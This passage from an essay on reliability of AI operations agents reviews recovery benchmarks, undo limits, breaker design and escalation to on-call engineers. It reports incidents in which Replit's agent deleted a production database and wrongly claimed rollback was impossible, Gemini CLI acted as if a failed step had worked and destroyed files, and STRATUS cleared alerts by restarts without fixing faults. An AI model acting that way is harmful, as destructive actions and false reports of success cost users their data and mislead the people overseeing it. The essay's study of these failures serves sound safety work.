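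Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop. With a 30% chance of a fault on each tool call, Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly, while six alternatives completed 0% to 7%. A seventh, which restores a saved state of the workflow and replays it, completed 53%, so the test doesn't clearly distinguish it from Atomix on recovery.

A second test used 500 cases in which an agent prepared an email and the workflow then failed, so the email should not have been sent.

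| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restore and replay | 200 |
| Reverse completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods matched Atomix's zero, but each needed more code for every tool. The last row matters most to an operator because the gate works only if someone has classified the command correctly. Atomix also can't hold back a command that bypasses it. If a transaction contains two irreversible commands, the first may succeed and the second fail, and no software above the tools can prevent that. The prototype runs as a single process, and none of these tests changed real infrastructure.

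### When a change breaks halfway

The remaining case is a single operation that stops partway. *UndoBench* tested this on four workflows with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The table shows the share of runs that recovered, counting only runs in which the agent could do the task when nothing went wrong.

| When the fault occurred | Plain retry | Retry with idempotency keys | Check before retrying |
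|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, with the reply lost | 43% | 46% | 75% |

Idempotency keys didn't help when an agent was stopped halfway through a workflow, because each key protects only one call and these workflows had several parts. The 26% came entirely from one workflow, which switched traffic to a new copy of a service. The check showed that the new copy was already running, so the agent only had to redirect the traffic.

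The other three workflows never recovered. In one, Git could not continue because the interrupted command had left a lock file behind. In another, the check couldn't detect a half-finished upload. In the third, an interrupted database change had created some tables that didn't match the database's own records. An agent that finds a leftover lock still can't recover if it has no permitted way to remove the lock, as with the deployment lock in the migration.

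One method in *UndoBench* kept a journal of changes but was given no reverse commands to run, so it retried instead. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well undo works, despite its name.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, recommends rollback and other practices for agents but notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Operators should rehearse their own rollbacks before they rely on them.

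### Actions with no real undo

Some infrastructure actions leave harm behind whatever the agent does next.

| Action | What an attempted undo leaves |
|---|---|
| Delete a server or volume that has no backup | No data to restore |
| Restart a busy server | Requests that failed during the restart |
| Restore a database from a snapshot | No record of changes since the snapshot |
| Page an engineer or notify customers | People who have already read the message |

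Agents misjudge what can be undone, and the essay *Remediation* describes an error in each direction. Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, proceeded as if it had succeeded, and destroyed a user's files by trying to move them there one at a time. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for files that no longer existed.

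The essay concludes that people or separate software may need to handle the recovery, because the agent would attempt the repair with the same false belief that caused the damage. The reverse commands that a harness records at the time of each change fit that advice, because they don't depend on the agent's memory.

### Who may close the breaker

After a wait, an ordinary breaker becomes half-open and lets one command through as a test. This suits a brief overload, but the timer expires whether or not a migration is still half-finished.

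| Who or what closes it | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The fault is temporary and the test is harmless | The agent resumes from an outdated plan |
| Health check | The check covers the damage that matters | Hidden damage passes |
| Agent | Only if other software verifies its evidence | The agent repeats its own mistake |
| Person | An outcome is unknown or data is at risk | Delay, or approval without a proper look |

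STRATUS declares a repair finished only when the original alert has cleared, users' requests succeed, and all components are running. Each check is weak on its own. For example, restarts "solved" eight of the benchmark problems by clearing the alert without fixing the fault.

All three checks could pass partway through the migration, with web-1 to web-3 serving customers on version 2.4, the rest on 2.3, and no alerts. Closing the breaker and resuming the migration should therefore be separate decisions. A health check can reopen the control plane to ordinary commands, while the migration stays on hold until someone has resolved the items left behind at step 6. The agent can gather the evidence for that decision, but it has to read the system's state again first, because the copying job has finished in the twenty minutes since the refusal and the agent's earlier information is out of date.

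### When the agent should call a person

Companies usually keep an engineer on call to answer urgent alerts at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, calls the on-call rotation "an admission of defeat". He argues that agents now write most code, while people still operate it much as before. He wants agents to answer every alert, fix what they can and alert a person only to something new, with the evidence already gathered. Tane has founded a company based on this idea, so he has a commercial interest in it, but the case for sparing people routine alerts is good.

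In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents to succeed in many cases but worries about an incident they can't handle. The agents might not recognise that they are stuck, and their repairs could make the incident worse before anyone joins the response. People would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done, possibly while the agents were still issuing commands.

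His argument rests on the general premise that a control system must be complex to handle many situations, but that this complexity makes it harder for people to predict. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a case where unexpected automation contributed to disaster.

Hochstein and Tane disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell when to give up. The results from *SREGym* partly support Hochstein. With no added disturbances, STRATUS made about twice as many repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis as after a correct one (an average of 3.82 versus 1.88). All the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and several found evidence of the real fault and dismissed it. But STRATUS still fixed about 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, which gives Tane some support. A rule to page someone after any doubtful diagnosis would prevent many of these successful repairs.

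A retry budget settles part of this dispute, because the harness can page a person when the budget runs out, whether or not the agent thinks it is stuck. The right size isn't obvious. STRATUS rarely succeeded at its first attempt, and in more than 30% of its first 13 problems it retried at least five times. Several attempts therefore seem reasonable if the system undoes each failure; otherwise, one or two is safer. A time limit should also apply, since STRATUS took 13.5 minutes per problem on average, which is a long time for a shop to be unable to take orders.

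When the engineer takes over, the harness should stop the agent and its helpers under the rules of card S2 so that they don't interfere. The page should list the commands sent, those still running, the locks held and the changes already reversed. It should label the diagnosis as a guess, because a wrong diagnosis stated confidently could delay the engineer more than having none. In *SREGym*, STRATUS's diagnosis was wrong in 38.5% of runs even without added disturbances.

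Too many pages cause alert fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a setup in which Claude reads every relevant alert and compares it with written rules to decide whether to page someone or wait until morning. One example rule sets the threshold at an error rate above 2% for more than five minutes. Claude also suggests changes to the rules after watching a new service for a few days. Written thresholds are easier to audit than a model's judgment of urgency, but an error threshold would miss a migration that stopped without errors while every server was healthy, so refusals that leave work unfinished need a separate rule.

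Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how often operations agents page people too late or for no reason. Papapanagiotou (2025), in slides for the SREcon engineering conference, sets a target of at least 70% helpful responses for an on-call agent. An agent could meet this target and still waste an engineer's time with up to 30% of its responses. Papapanagiotou also requires a preview, a reason, a ticket and a person's confirmation for every change. This is much stricter than Tane's proposal and would produce many more requests for people to read.

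Agents can also create extra alerts by retrying a page. In one *UndoBench* task, the confirmation of an urgent page was lost, and plain retries sent a duplicate every time. As with other commands, a key for each incident prevents this if the paging service supports one.

A page can also fail silently. tianpan.co's *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026) points out that "acknowledge" can mean either "I have seen this" or "I am now responsible for it". Agents usually mean the first, but the paging system may treat it as the second and stop trying to reach anyone else. If an agent acknowledges the alert about the failed migration at 14:30 and then runs out of budget, the engineer may sleep until morning while the deployment lock stays in place. The escalation timer should therefore keep running after an agent acknowledges an alert, until a health check confirms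 the repair or a person accepts responsibility.
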